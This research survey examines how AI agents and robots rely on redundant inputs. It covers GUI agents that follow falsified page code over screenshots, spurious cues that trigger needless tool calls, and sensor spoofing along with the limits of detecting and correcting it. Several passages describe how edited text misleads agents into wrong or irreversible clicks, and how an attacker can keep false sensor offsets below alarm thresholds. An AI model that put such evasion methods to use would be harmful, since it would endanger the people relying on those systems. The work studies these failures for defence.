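Language-model agents can similarly learn to respond to irrelevant cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python code. They added a short cue, such as a tag resembling a web-index reference, to every factual question. The cue was redundant with the question, since either one showed which tool to use.

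They then added the cue to mathematics problems that didn't need a search. On school-level problems, the web-index tag raised the share of search calls from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so someone who checked only the final answers would hardly have noticed the extra searches. On harder problems, the tag raised the share of search calls from 2.7% to 22.6%.

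The agent still followed the content of the question more often than the cue, so this is partial reliance rather than collapse. Testing whether the agent also needed the cue would require removing it from factual questions and counting how often the agent still searched.

The effect appeared only for the tool the agent had learned to use well. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. When the researchers attached code-related cues to the mathematics problems, they did not reliably increase Python calls on factual questions. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-related cues attached to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The model probably associated "web index" with searching before this training, which made that cue easier to learn.

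A weaker correlation removed most of the effect. The researchers tested this with an instruction to put the final answer inside tags, a format common in search-based systems. When search questions made up 80% of the training examples with this cue, the cue raised needless searches on the harder problems by 11.7 points. At 70%, it had no effect. But this apparent threshold comes from one cue and one training run at each level, and the increase at 50% was 2.1 points, so small differences may be noise. Penalising tool calls that another model judged unnecessary nearly eliminated the effect.

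### When a useless camera stops the robot

Policies do not always rely on their best sensor alone. Yang and colleagues, who described the robot that stopped at the shelf, found that disturbing the other sensors often does harm. In one of their examples, a robot drives across a room with a head camera that shows the way and two wrist cameras that show only the floor. Placing unfamiliar objects in view of the wrist cameras can stop the robot, although the head camera's image is unchanged. The policy seems to have learned to treat a particular floor as a sign that the robot is on the right path.

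They divide entanglement into two failure modes. *Nuisance sensitivity* means that disturbing a sensor changes the robot's actions even when that sensor shows nothing relevant. *Single-modality insufficiency* means that the robot no longer acts as it did with all its sensors, even though one intact sensor shows enough for the task.

The table shows how often the baseline, a VLA called π0.5 with no special protection, succeeded at object-handling tasks in which at least two cameras were useful.

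| Condition | Simulation, 36 skills | Real two-armed robot, 40 trials |
|---|---|---|
| All cameras intact | 12.5% | 28 (70%) |
| Useless camera disturbed | 9.4% | 21 (52.5%) |
| Only one useful camera intact | 2.8% | 10 (25%) |
| Unfamiliar object in view | – | 12 (30%) |

There is strong evidence that a single modality is not enough. Judging by the mean and its standard error, the policy succeeded at only one of the 36 skills in simulation when it had one useful camera. But as with the robot at the shelf, we can't tell from this kind of failure whether the problem is entanglement or collapse.

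A policy that ignores a useless sensor has no reason to fail when that sensor changes, so nuisance sensitivity can show that a policy hasn't learned to ignore it. The table's evidence for this sensitivity is weaker because, on the real robot, the 95% intervals for the first two conditions overlap (55–82% and 37–67%). A third robot gives clearer evidence. It used one camera and two touch sensors to find marks and cracks on surfaces, but only its right touch sensor was useful. When the researchers disturbed the other two sensors, success fell from 18 to 8 trials out of 20, and the 95% intervals don't overlap (70–97% and 22–61%).

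The simulation results also depend on how Yang and colleagues defined a useless camera, which was one that showed almost nothing of the object being handled in at least 75% of the frames. Such a camera could still have been useful in the other frames, or have shown something else that mattered. They also disturbed the simulated cameras with black patches, which were unfamiliar as well as uninformative. The stalled robot is stronger evidence, because the objects on the floor were real and changed only what the wrist cameras saw.

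### How redundant the inputs were

Few of these experiments used exactly redundant inputs, and most of those that did placed both inputs in the same image or prompt.

| Inputs | Fact that both indicate | Overlap during training |
|---|---|---|
| Joint readings and cameras | Distance from the hand to the table or another fixed object | Exact |
| Coin and end wall | How soon the reward will come | Exact, within one image |
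| Colour and shape of the goal in a maze | Which object to reach | Exact, within one image |
| Added cue and question | Which tool to call | Exact in the main runs, within one prompt |
| Physical measurements, laser and images | The car's position on the track | Partial |
| Colour images and point clouds | Where objects are | Partial |
| Head and wrist cameras | Where the target is | Partial, and varies during the task |

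Only the joint-reading study used separate sensors that were exactly redundant, and only for objects that never moved. It is also the clearest case of a robot relying on one sensor and neglecting another. The best evidence for entanglement comes from sensors that overlapped partly or not at all. None of these experiments gave a robot two sensors that always carried the same information, so the claim that a robot would ignore a true duplicate is still a prediction from the theory and from the experiments on classifiers.

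## Software agents that read both the screen and the code behind it

A software agent that operates a computer comes closer than most robots to having two channels that carry exactly the same information. If a travel website has a button labelled "Reservations", the agent can read that word in a screenshot or in the page's code, where the browser got it. As long as the screenshot and the code are from the same moment, each is redundant given the other for this one fact.

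### Two views of one screen

The text view has two common forms. The *document object model* (DOM) is the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. The *accessibility tree*, which browsers and operating systems generate for assistive technology such as screen readers, lists each interface element's role, name and state. *Snapshots*, a page of Playwright's documentation for a tool that lets agents control a browser, shows the tree for a to-do list, which includes a checkbox named "Toggle Todo" with the reference e10. To tick the box, the agent sends a click command with that reference.

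An agent that works from a screenshot has to give the coordinates of the point to click, as Iqbal (2026) explains in *What It Is, Not What It Says*. Some agents receive both the screenshot and the page code. *Probe to Act* (2026) describes hybrids whose screenshots have numbered boxes, each linked to an entry in that code.

The screenshot and the text view overlap only partly. *Tactile* (2026) points out that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without revealing whether it belongs to a button that currently works. The text view may leave out a chart or a picture.

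Which view works better depends on the model. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of tests with the accessibility tree and 48.9% with pixels, while GPT-5.4 did about equally well with either (81.5% and 83.8%). For small models that run on a phone, *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (2026) found that combining the two views did not consistently beat using either alone. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, makes the screenshot its main input because the quality of the text view differs between platforms. The two phone-agent frameworks that Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) examined in *Not an A11y* instead rely mainly on the accessibility tree, which can also contain text that the user never sees.

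### How the two views come apart

One reason the screenshot and the page code can differ is timing. The software that runs the agent may copy the code first and take the screenshot a moment later, and a share price, clock or counter can change in between.

Other differences between the screen and the accessibility tree last longer. The tree contains only what developers supply, and they often leave descriptions out. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) counted missing descriptions in datasets of app interfaces. In the newer one, about 43% of the elements that needed a description lacked one, and for input controls the figure was 73%. These are upper bounds, because the data don't separate meaningful images from decorative ones, which need no description. Developers can also hide an element from the tree or move it to another branch, and some visible areas appear in the tree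 only as placeholders, as Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) note in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*.

Some websites disguise their numbers. *WebFovea* (2026) describes pages whose code contains rarely used characters that only the site's own font draws as digits. A person sees the correct number, but an agent that reads the code gets the wrong characters. On one site, the disguised characters made up only 3.5% of a line of text, but they were the value the agent needed.

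### One channel changed at a time

The most direct test of whether agents rely on the screen or the code behind it comes from a July 2026 paper on graphical user interface (GUI) agents, *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It uses 735 multiple-choice questions, with shuffled answers, about real web, phone and desktop screens. Each question asks about a single fact, such as the text of a highlighted control, and the correct answer is always what the screen shows.

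For 230 of the probes, the researchers edited the text view and left the screenshot unchanged. In one, the highlighted control is labeled "Reservations" in the screenshot, and they changed the matching text in the page code to "Budget Truck", another phrase from the same page. A model that answers "Reservations" from the screenshot alone can evidently read the control, so if it answers "Budget Truck" when also given the edited code, the code has overridden what it could read in the screenshot.

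The *Perception-Fusion Gap* (PFG) is the rate at which this happens. Let C be the set of probes that a model answers correctly from the screenshot alone, let b be the false value in the code, and let ŷ be the model's answer when it has both views. Then

$$\mathrm{PFG}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i=b_i\big].$$

In an example of 100 probes, with round figures close to those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, the model answers 86 correctly from the screenshots alone. With the edited code added, it gives the false value 40 times. Fourteen of those cases don't count because it had already misread the screenshot. That leaves 26 of the 86 probes it first answered correctly, a gap of 0.30.

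These are the results for the 120 probes about text on web pages:

| Model | Correct from screenshot alone | Follows the edited code | PFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 41% | 0.30 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 51% | 0.45 |
| gpt-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 0.51 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 90% | 61% | 0.57 |
| gpt-4o | 92% | 72% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 77% | 0.71 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 79% | 0.75 |

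A model could pass the screenshot test by guessing from the rest of the page instead of reading the control. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues also showed the four open models a tight crop of the control. When they counted only the probes that a model answered correctly from the crop, its gap changed by at most 0.06.

People rarely make this mistake. Two annotators who saw both the screenshot and the text view chose the false value on about 3% of 120 sampled probes. But some of the difference between people and models may come from how each understood the question. The annotators' task was to pick the value on the screen, whereas the models had a neutral prompt. When the researchers told gpt-5.4 that the screenshot was authoritative, its gap on web text fell from 0.51 to 0.05.

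Models followed the screenshot much more often when the fact was not a piece of text. For phone controls such as icons and switches, five of the seven models followed it on 80% to 98% of probes. The exceptions were gpt-5.4-nano, the smallest of the OpenAI models, and OS-Atlas, whose developers had trained it to act on lists of interface elements. OS-Atlas followed the text view on 60% of these probes, although it could recognise the icons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a model to use the text view also teaches it to trust it.

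### Stale pages and ghost elements

Edited pages might not resemble the ones agents meet in practice, so Zhang and colleagues collected 225 disagreements between the screenshot and the page code from 38 live, unedited websites. In some, the software copied the page code and waited before taking the screenshot, and by then a ticker, clock or counter had changed. Two annotators checked the answers, which left 42 of these stale cases from 11 sites.

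The four open models followed the outdated code in 38% to 88% of these cases. The rates are imprecise because there were so few cases. The lower end of the 95% interval is 25% for the best model and 75% for the worst.

Other natural disagreements between the two views had little effect. Many elements have a hidden label or tooltip worded differently from the visible text, and the models followed these on at most 8% of probes. This seems to be because a label describes the element, while a stale value looks like a plausible reading of the field in question. An agent is therefore most likely to go wrong where the two views are normally exact duplicates.

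The text view can also list elements that are not on the screen. In CLAY, a set of Android screens that people checked by hand, 10.6% of the entries had no valid counterpart on the screen, and 37.4% of screens had at least one such entry. Zhang and colleagues took 250 candidates from this set, kept the 114 that two people agreed were absent, and asked the models whether each one was visible.

| Model | Follows stale page code | Reports a ghost element as visible | Same, when it had noticed the absence from the screenshot alone |
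|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% | 99% | 98% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 45% | 75% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 76% | 19% | 2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 88% | 94% | 93% |

The models' perception was weaker here than on web text. From the screenshot alone, they noticed the missing element in only 45% to 77% of cases, so the last column is the better evidence that the text view overrode what they had seen.

### What pulls the answer towards the text

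To find out why Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed a false value in the code instead of the screen, Zhang and colleagues set the numbers that represent the false value's words inside the model to zero and let it choose again. On web text, the model switched to the answer on the screen in 63% of the cases where it had followed the code. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen words in the code had this effect in only 3%.

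That 63% is close to the maximum possible. In the worked case above, the model had read the screenshot correctly in only 26 of the 40 cases (65%) where it followed the code, so removing the copied value could restore a correct answer in only those 26. That single value therefore accounts for nearly the whole effect in this model. The same calculation for InternVL3-8B suggests that it had read the screenshot correctly in about 85% of such cases, yet removing the value restored only 30% of its answers. Something else must also keep that model from using the screenshot, unless the zeros themselves disrupted it, as a black camera image can disrupt a robot.

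gpt-5.4 followed the page code 55% of the time, and deleting the false value cut that rate to 14%. Shortening the code or changing its format changed the rate by at most 3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the models process the screenshot and then override it, because the gradients on the image were similar whether a model followed the image or the code. This is weak evidence, since nearly any input to a network has some gradient. The models' accuracy when given only screenshots is more convincing.

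Agents are sometimes right to rely on the text view. In a reverse test with 180 probes, the researchers blurred the relevant part of the screenshot until it was unreadable and left the text view truthful. With only the blurred screenshot, two models answered 54% and 59% of the probes correctly, which is close to chance. With the text view added, they scored 95% and 100%.

This suggests that the text view dominates when the two views conflict, not that the models have lost the ability to use screenshots. They can use either view when the other is missing or unreadable, but they give too little weight to a clear screenshot when the text contradicts it. An agent that always ignored the text view would fail the reverse test, where the text is right and the screenshot is misleading.

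### The action format determines the error

Zhang and colleagues next asked models to click an element with a given label, in an Android emulator and in MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks. The models received a screenshot and a list of the elements with their text and coordinates. In the conflict condition, the researchers swapped the target's text with another element's text in the list and changed nothing else. Three general-purpose open models then clicked the wrong element on 91% to 100% of probes, compared with at most 5% when the list matched the screenshot.

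These error rates are far higher than the gaps for questions, probably because the models had to answer with a number from the list. To test the effect of the answer format, the researchers kept the model and the Android screens the same and changed only how the model named its target. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| How the model names its target | Wrong clicks when the views agree | Follows the edited text | Wrong clicks when the views conflict |
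|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 43% | 11% | 50% |
| Element identifier | 12% | 64% | 84% |
| Position in the list | 4% | 90% | 95% |
| Text label | 2% | 98% | 100% |

The more directly an answer refers to the text view, the more often the model follows false text. Answering with coordinates largely prevents that error, but this model missed 43% of targets that way even without a conflict. Specialised training helps. UGround and Aguvis, two models built to output coordinates, followed the edited text on only 2% to 7% of probes, and their total error under conflict on the web tasks was 5% and 11%.

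Agents that click coordinates can still act on entries that aren't visible on the screen. The researchers added an entry to the list that had no counterpart on the screen and asked the model to click it. The model should have reported that it wasn't there. When answering in coordinates, Qwen2.5-VL-7B acted on the invisible entry in 84% of cases and OS-Atlas in all of them. Both models still received the list, so this doesn't show how an agent that receives only the screenshot would behave.

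Reading the screen correctly did not ensure a correct click. The researchers gave gpt-5.4 a click task on 120 web conflicts and grouped the results by the answer it had given about the same control. It clicked the wrong element 65% of the time when it had given the false value and 26% of the time when it had given the value on the screen. In all other cases it failed to find the element, so it never clicked the right one. A correct belief made the agent more likely to stop, which is safer than a wrong click but doesn't complete the task. None of the four remedies that Zhang and colleagues compared solved the problem without drawbacks.

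### One wrong first step

An agent that misreads one screen sees another after its next action, so it might notice the mistake and recover. Zhang and colleagues tested this with MiniWoB++ tasks of up to six clicks. For each model, they ran the same 62 tasks once with truthful views throughout and once with conflicting views at the first step only.

When the views were truthful, three open models completed 77% to 86% of the tasks. A conflict between the views at the first step alone reduced this to between 21% and 29%. The models recovered from a wrong first click 41% to 63% of the time when a task needed only one click, because the next screen showed the error. They recovered at most 3% of the time when a task needed two or more clicks.

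The tasks may explain part of this. Nearly half (30 of 62) required clicking buttons in a set order, and a wrong first click may make such a task impossible to complete. Zhang and colleagues describe the mechanism as committing to a branch from which the agent cannot return. The result is a warning about tasks with irreversible steps, such as sending a message, but it is less informative about tasks where an agent can go back and try again.

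### Text against images in other models

Models that take images and text also tend to trust text over visual evidence in tasks that don't involve computer screens. Some researchers have called this "blind faith in text". *Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 620 video clips in which a speaker's words suggest the wrong emotion, as in sarcasm. Adding a transcript to the muted video lowered the models' accuracy at judging the emotion by 46 to 53 percentage points. The researchers had chosen clips whose transcripts mislead text-only models, so the size of the drop can't be generalized to ordinary speech. But the result does show that the models followed the words over visual evidence they had been able to use.

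Other tests found the opposite preference. When Yan and colleagues gave models a sentence, an image and a sound that all disagreed, the models mostly followed the image. They also tested the inputs in pairs. Given only an image and a sentence, all ten models followed the image more often than the sentence. Two of them had followed the sentence in 52% of the three-way conflicts, so adding a third input can change which input a model follows.

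The order of the inputs matters too. In *Same evidence, different judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions and the question fixed and swapped only the positions of an image and a false description. In three vision models, the share of answers that followed the image was 12 to 28 percentage points higher when the image came last. The order made little difference when unrelated text replaced the false description.

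An earlier study found that models follow the text more when the image comes last. Li and colleagues found the opposite and traced the contradiction to the prompt. In the earlier design, the task instructions and a warning about the text moved together with the text description. When Li and colleagues reproduced that design with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, putting the image last lowered image-following by 28.6 points. When they kept the instructions and the warning in one place, the same change raised it by 9.5 points.

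Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested 13 models on conflicts between a passage of text and a picture of another passage. They scored each model from −100 (always follows the text) to 100 (always follows the picture). Reversing the order of the text and the picture changed the sign of the score for 8 of the 13 models on one dataset and 6 on another. GPT-5.4 scored 2 with the picture first and 63 with the text first on one dataset, but 4 and 7 on the other.

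Researchers haven't settled whether an agent should see the screenshot before or after the page code. Zhang and colleagues found that showing gpt-5.4 the screenshot first cut the rate at which it followed false page code from 55% to 24%, but the results of Li and Lee and their colleagues would suggest putting the screenshot last.

Some of the preference comes from how software prepares the image. Lee and colleagues left Qwen2.5-VL-7B's weights unchanged but gave it images cut up the way another model, LLaVA, receives them. In a test with only one source at a time, Qwen's score fell from 10 to −37, close to LLaVA's −35.

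### Strong evidence or a heavy weight

A model may follow the text because it trusts text more, or because the text in front of it is stronger evidence. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) separated these explanations in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They measured a model's preference as log-odds, which are positive when it favors the text's answer and negative when it favors the image's, and fitted the formula

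$$s=\beta_T\,e_T+\beta_V\,e_V+\pi_0.$$

Here e_T and e_V are the strengths of the evidence from the text and the image, each measured by giving the model only that input. The weights β_T and β_V are how much each counts when the model is given both, and π₀ is the model's preference when it is given neither.

Suppose the text's evidence is 3, the image's is −1.5, the weights are 0.6 and 1, and there is no prior preference. Then s = 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, and the model chooses the text's answer with 57% probability, even though it gives the image more weight. If blur halves the image's evidence, s rises to 1.05 and the probability to 74%.

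Barua and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On clear inputs, the text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image, but two of the four models gave text only 56% to 68% of the weight they gave images. The text's greater strength is unsurprising, since it stated the answer and the model had to interpret the image. The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in preferences when both inputs were degraded, even though the researchers had fitted it on cases where at most one was degraded. A rule that follows the more confident channel did much worse.

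The same account could apply to web pages. Page code gives a label as text, while a screenshot has to be read, so models could follow the code even without treating code as more reliable. The account would also explain why blurring the screenshot makes models rely on the code. But Barua and colleagues did not test interfaces, and an additive rule doesn't by itself explain why the choice between coordinates and list numbers matters so much.

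Models' response to poor quality also varies by task. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) made either the image or the text progressively harder to read. When the image showed one arithmetic problem and the text gave another, five of six open models moved away from damaged text more strongly than from damaged images. When a chart contradicted a written report, all six moved away more strongly from the damaged chart, as did GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash. The reversal remained after adjusting for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy.

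### What larger models fixed

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the larger Qwen model reported ghost elements only 2% of the time after noticing that they were missing, compared with 98% for the smaller model. But the larger model followed false text more often, with a gap of 0.71 compared with 0.30. The two models also belong to different generations, so size may not explain either difference. The difference between the OpenAI models also depended on the task. On phone icons and switches, gpt-5.4 followed the screenshot 96% of the time and gpt-5.4-nano 42%, but their gaps on web text were close (0.51 and 0.57).

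Wang and colleagues compared language models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, all very small by current standards, in the same emotion-recognition system and found no consistent improvement with size. When the words conflicted with the other inputs, the models followed the words in 53% to 65% of cases, although they answered 63% to 73% of the same cases correctly without the words.

Lee and colleagues' comparison covers a wider range. Negative scores show a bias towards text and positive scores a bias towards images. On one dataset, InternVL3 with 8 billion parameters scored −93 when the picture came first and 59 when the text came first. The version with 38 billion scored −21 and 85. The larger model was less biased towards text when the picture came first and more biased towards images when the text came first, but it still favoured whichever came last.

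## What one false input can do to an agent that averages, votes or trusts

The web agents that followed edited page code had the correct label in the screenshot but did not use it. The harm from one false input depends on how an agent combines its inputs, and is easy to calculate for a few simple rules.

### One sensor wrong by 30 m

Suppose a delivery robot has three sensors that measure how far along a street it is. Their errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 m. An attacker makes one sensor report a position 30 m too far ahead.

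A robot that relies only on the falsified sensor is about 30 m wrong, while one that relies only on an honest sensor has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1 m. A robot that averages all three is 10 m wrong, because the average includes a third of the false sensor's error. A robot that takes the median, the middle of the three readings, has a typical error of 1 m. The false reading is almost always the largest, so the median is the larger of the two honest readings, which shifts the estimate towards the false position by 0.56 m on average.

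The robot could also let the sensors vote. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes a method for N sensors of which an attacker controls at most q. The vehicle's software compares every group of N − q sensors to find the one that agrees best. For the robot, that group is the two uncompromised sensors, and their average has a typical error of 0.71 m.

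| Rule | Typical error, no attack | One sensor 30 m off | One sensor 300 m off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the falsified sensor | 1 m | 30 m | 300 m |
| Rely on an honest sensor | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| Average all three | 0.58 m | 10 m | 100 m |
| Take the median | 0.67 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| Average the closest pair | 0.80 m | 0.71 m | 0.71 m |

Averaging is the most accurate rule when nobody interferes, but an attacker can move the average as far as they like by making a false input larger. Taking the median instead makes this robot only 9 cm less accurate in normal operation.

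### Which sensor is worth attacking

A robot whose training has collapsed onto one sensor is in one of the table's first two rows, and the attacker's choice of sensor determines which. Let the robot's estimate be a weighted average of the three readings, with weights that add up to 1. Falsifying sensor i by δ moves the estimate by w_i δ. An attacker who picks a sensor at random therefore moves it by an average of

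$$\frac{w_1\delta+w_2\delta+w_3\delta}{3}=\frac{\delta}{3},$$

which is 10 m here, whatever the weights. An attacker who knows the weights picks the largest one. That moves the estimate by 10 m if the weights are equal and by 30 m if the robot has collapsed onto one sensor.

So collapse doesn't increase the average effect of a blind attack, but it concentrates the effect in one sensor. Whether that is worse depends on how much error the robot can tolerate. If it crashes only when its position is more than 15 m wrong, averaging protects it from a single reading that is off by 30 m, while the collapsed robot crashes in one in three blind attacks and in every informed attack. If an error of 5 m is enough to cause a crash, averaging is worse against a blind attacker, because every attack makes the robot crash.

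An attacker can often find out which sensor the robot follows. Anyone with a copy of the robot can test this with single-channel swaps. Without a copy, they could guess that it follows whichever input is easiest to decode, since every architecture that Shah and colleagues tried relied on the same input. This guess is less reliable if the random starting weights determine which input the robot follows, as in the theory of Huang and colleagues.

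Collapse also leaves the defender with only one channel to protect. If that channel is very hard to falsify, a collapsed agent could be safer than one that also averages in a channel anyone with a radio transmitter can falsify. But training selects for inputs that are strong or easy to decode, and neither property makes an input hard to falsify.

### Two sensors can raise an alarm but not settle it

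If the robot loses one of its accurate sensors, the remaining two might give its position as 100 m and 130 m. Random errors would almost never produce such a gap, so the robot can tell that one reading is false, but not which one. The median of two readings is their average, here 115 m, which is 15 m off. Two sensors therefore allow *detection* (knowing that some input is false) but not *correction* (recovering the true value).

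Detecting a false input is enough if the system can safely stop. Many aircraft have a device that pushes the nose down when the wing is close to stalling. According to Code7700, a pilot-training site, most of these systems use two sensors to measure the wing's angle to the airflow. If the sensors disagree, the system may only alert the pilots instead of pushing the nose down.

The Boeing 737 MAX also had two of these sensors, but MCAS, the software that could push its nose down, used only one at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading from that sensor sent Lion Air Flight 610 into a dive that killed all 189 people on board, as AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures Boeing FAA and Crew* (2019) reports. Investigators also found fault with maintenance, regulators and the crew. An alert that should have shown that the sensors disagreed was not working, and the House Transportation Committee's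 *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* devotes a chapter to that failure. The accident involved no attacker, and engineers rather than training had decided which sensor counted, but it shows what can happen when a system has a second sensor and doesn't use it.

A disagreement test has to allow for ordinary noise, so it can miss small falsehoods. The difference between two honest sensors with 1 m of noise each has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 m. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives criteria for satellite receivers that check their own signals: at most 0.002 alarms an hour, and at least a 99.9% chance of detecting an error that exceeds the protection limit. If the robot compares its sensors once a second and the noise is independent each time, 0.002 alarms an hour requires an alarm threshold of about 5 standard deviations, or 7.1 m. A single comparison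 then has a 99.9% chance of catching a false reading only if the reading is off by at least 11.5 m.

An attacker who can read the honest sensor can make the false one report exactly 7 m more than it does, and the alarm will never sound. A robot that averages the two will then be off by 3.5 m, and a robot that relies on the false sensor will be off by 7 m. An attacker who can't read the honest sensor has less freedom, because noise sometimes pushes the difference over the threshold. Adding a constant 4 m to the false reading would set off the alarm about once a minute, while adding 1 m would set it off less than once a day.

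A robot with a single sensor can still compare each reading with its own recent positions. This would reveal a sudden 30 m jump, but a false offset that grows by half a metre a second reaches 30 m in a minute without one. SatSleuth's material on satellite navigation warns that a Kalman filter, the standard method for this kind of tracking, can miss such slow drift. A second, unspoofed sensor would expose the drift after about 14 seconds, when the two readings differed by more than 7 m.

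The robot can also actively look for small falsehoods. In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, Tian, Li and Zhong (2026) studied false readings that stay within the known limits of sensor noise. Their controller adds small extra commands to widen the gap between the readings possible with an attack and those possible without one. They tested it in simulation on a drone with falsified satellite and laser data. The method needs some sensors that the attacker can't reach, to provide a standard for comparison.

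### Why more than twice as many sensors

With three sensors, the robot can correct one false reading. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved the general limit in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. If an attacker falsifies s sensors, the true state can be recovered only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2s sensors. Recovery is therefore possible only if fewer than half the sensors are attacked.

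The proof describes two situations that would produce the same data. Suppose four sensors measure the robot's position and an attacker controls two of them. Two sensors read 100 m and two read 130 m. Either the robot is at 100 m and the attacker has falsified the second pair, or it is at 130 m and the attacker has falsified the first. The readings are the same either way, so no method of combining them can always be right. A fifth sensor that the attacker doesn't control would give the correct position a majority.

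Whether a robot can correct a false position reading depends on how many of its sensors would read differently if it were somewhere else, not on how many it has. Suppose a robot has two position sensors and a speedometer. If it were 30 m further along the street, both position sensors would read differently, but the speedometer would not. Because only two sensors register the difference, the robot can't correct even one false position reading.

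The theorem assumes that the system is linear with known dynamics, that the honest sensors have no noise, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout but can make them report anything. It assumes nothing about the starting state. If the robot in the last example knew where it had started, it could add up its speed over time to get a third estimate of its position. Fawzi and colleagues mention such prior knowledge but don't pursue it.

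In almost all linear systems, errors can be corrected if fewer than half the sensors are false, but finding the false ones may require searching through very many combinations. After a certain point, waiting for more data doesn't raise this limit. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, explains that some limit on the attacker is essential because each new measurement adds an equation, but also adds an unknown if any sensor may be false.

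Detecting a false input takes less redundancy than correcting it. According to *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025), detection is possible if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any s sensors are removed, while correction requires that they still do so after any 2s are removed. Satellite navigation fits this pattern. A receiver needs four satellites to find its three coordinates and the time. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2009), says it needs five to detect a faulty satellite and six to exclude it.

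Marzullo's *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990) had reached a similar limit for noisy sensors. In his method each sensor reports an interval, and an honest sensor's interval always contains the true value. Suppose the robot is at 0 m and every honest sensor is accurate to within 3 m. Sensor A reads 0.5 and reports −2.5 to 3.5, sensor B reads −1 and reports −4 to 2, and the false sensor C reads 30 and reports 27 to 33. If at most one sensor is false, the true value lies in at least two of the intervals, so it is between −2.5 and 2. C's interval is outside that range, so C must be false.

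A more careful attacker makes C read 6, so that it reports 3 to 9. C now overlaps A but not B. Either B or C must be false, and the agent can't tell which from the readings. Marzullo's rule covers both possibilities with the range −2.5 to 3.5. This range is wider but still contains the truth, as Rushby (2002) confirmed with a machine-checked proof in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*. Rushby also describes a weakness that an attacker could exploit. If C's reading falls from 6.6 to 6.4, the upper end of the range jumps from 2 to 3.5, which could jolt the controls. A later rule avoids the jump by giving a wider range from the start.

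The attacker can also make C report an absurdly wide interval, such as −100 to 100. Every point in A or B then lies in two intervals, and the range grows to −4 to 3.5, wider than either honest sensor's interval. Software can reject the report if it has been given C's expected precision. Marzullo showed that, without that information, the result is guaranteed to be at least as precise as some honest sensor's only if fewer than a third of the sensors are false, so tolerating one false sensor requires at least four sensors in total. In a simulation with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that Marzullo's rule performed well when no more than a third were faulty.

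The impossibility proof covers every way of turning readings into an estimate, so under its assumptions it applies to any neural network, however well trained. But the guarantee that errors can be corrected when fewer than half the sensors are false holds only for methods built to achieve it, so a network with five sensors may still follow a single false one.

### What independence buys

More sensors help only if one cause can't make several of them wrong together. Suppose each of three sensors fails 1% of the time, and the robot accepts whatever two of them agree on. If the failures are independent, and failed sensors always agree with each other (the worst case), the majority is wrong with probability

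$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx 0.0003,$$

or 0.03%. That is about 34 times better than a single sensor. Now suppose that some of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut or a bad map, that affects all three at once.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Wrong majority | Improvement over one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 34-fold |
| 10% | 0.12% | 8-fold |
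| 50% | 0.51% | 2-fold |
| All | 1% | None |

If just a tenth of the failures share a common cause, wrong majorities become four times as frequent. An attacker is worse than most common causes, because accidental faults rarely produce the same wrong value, while an attacker can feed the same wrong value to several inputs.

Comparing signals from different satellites works well when one satellite is faulty, but a spoofer can use a single transmitter to send a receiver false versions of all the signals. *GNSS Spoofing Detection* describes an attack in which the false signals first match the real ones and then gradually diverge from them. Because the errors are consistent with a single false position, a simple comparison between satellites shows no conflict.

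A false GPS signal can affect several systems in an aircraft at once. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing* (2024) counts 41,000 flights that encountered spoofing between July 15 and August 15, 2024. It lists the flight management system, the clock, the terrain warning system and the weather radar among the affected equipment, since all of them use GPS. A crew that checked the flight management position against the terrain display could find that the two matched perfectly because both had the same error.

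Even a source with a different name may not be independent. Honeywell Aerospace makes an inertial system that tracks motion from inside the aircraft. According to the company's *Inertial Reference Systems GPS Spoofing Honeywell Sets the Record Straight*, spoofing in flight does not affect the system's pure inertial output, but the hybrid output mixes in GPS. IATA, the airline association, warns in its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) that spoofing sometimes produces false positions without any cockpit warning, and recommends checking the position against ground radio beacons, inertial navigation, visual references and air traffic control.

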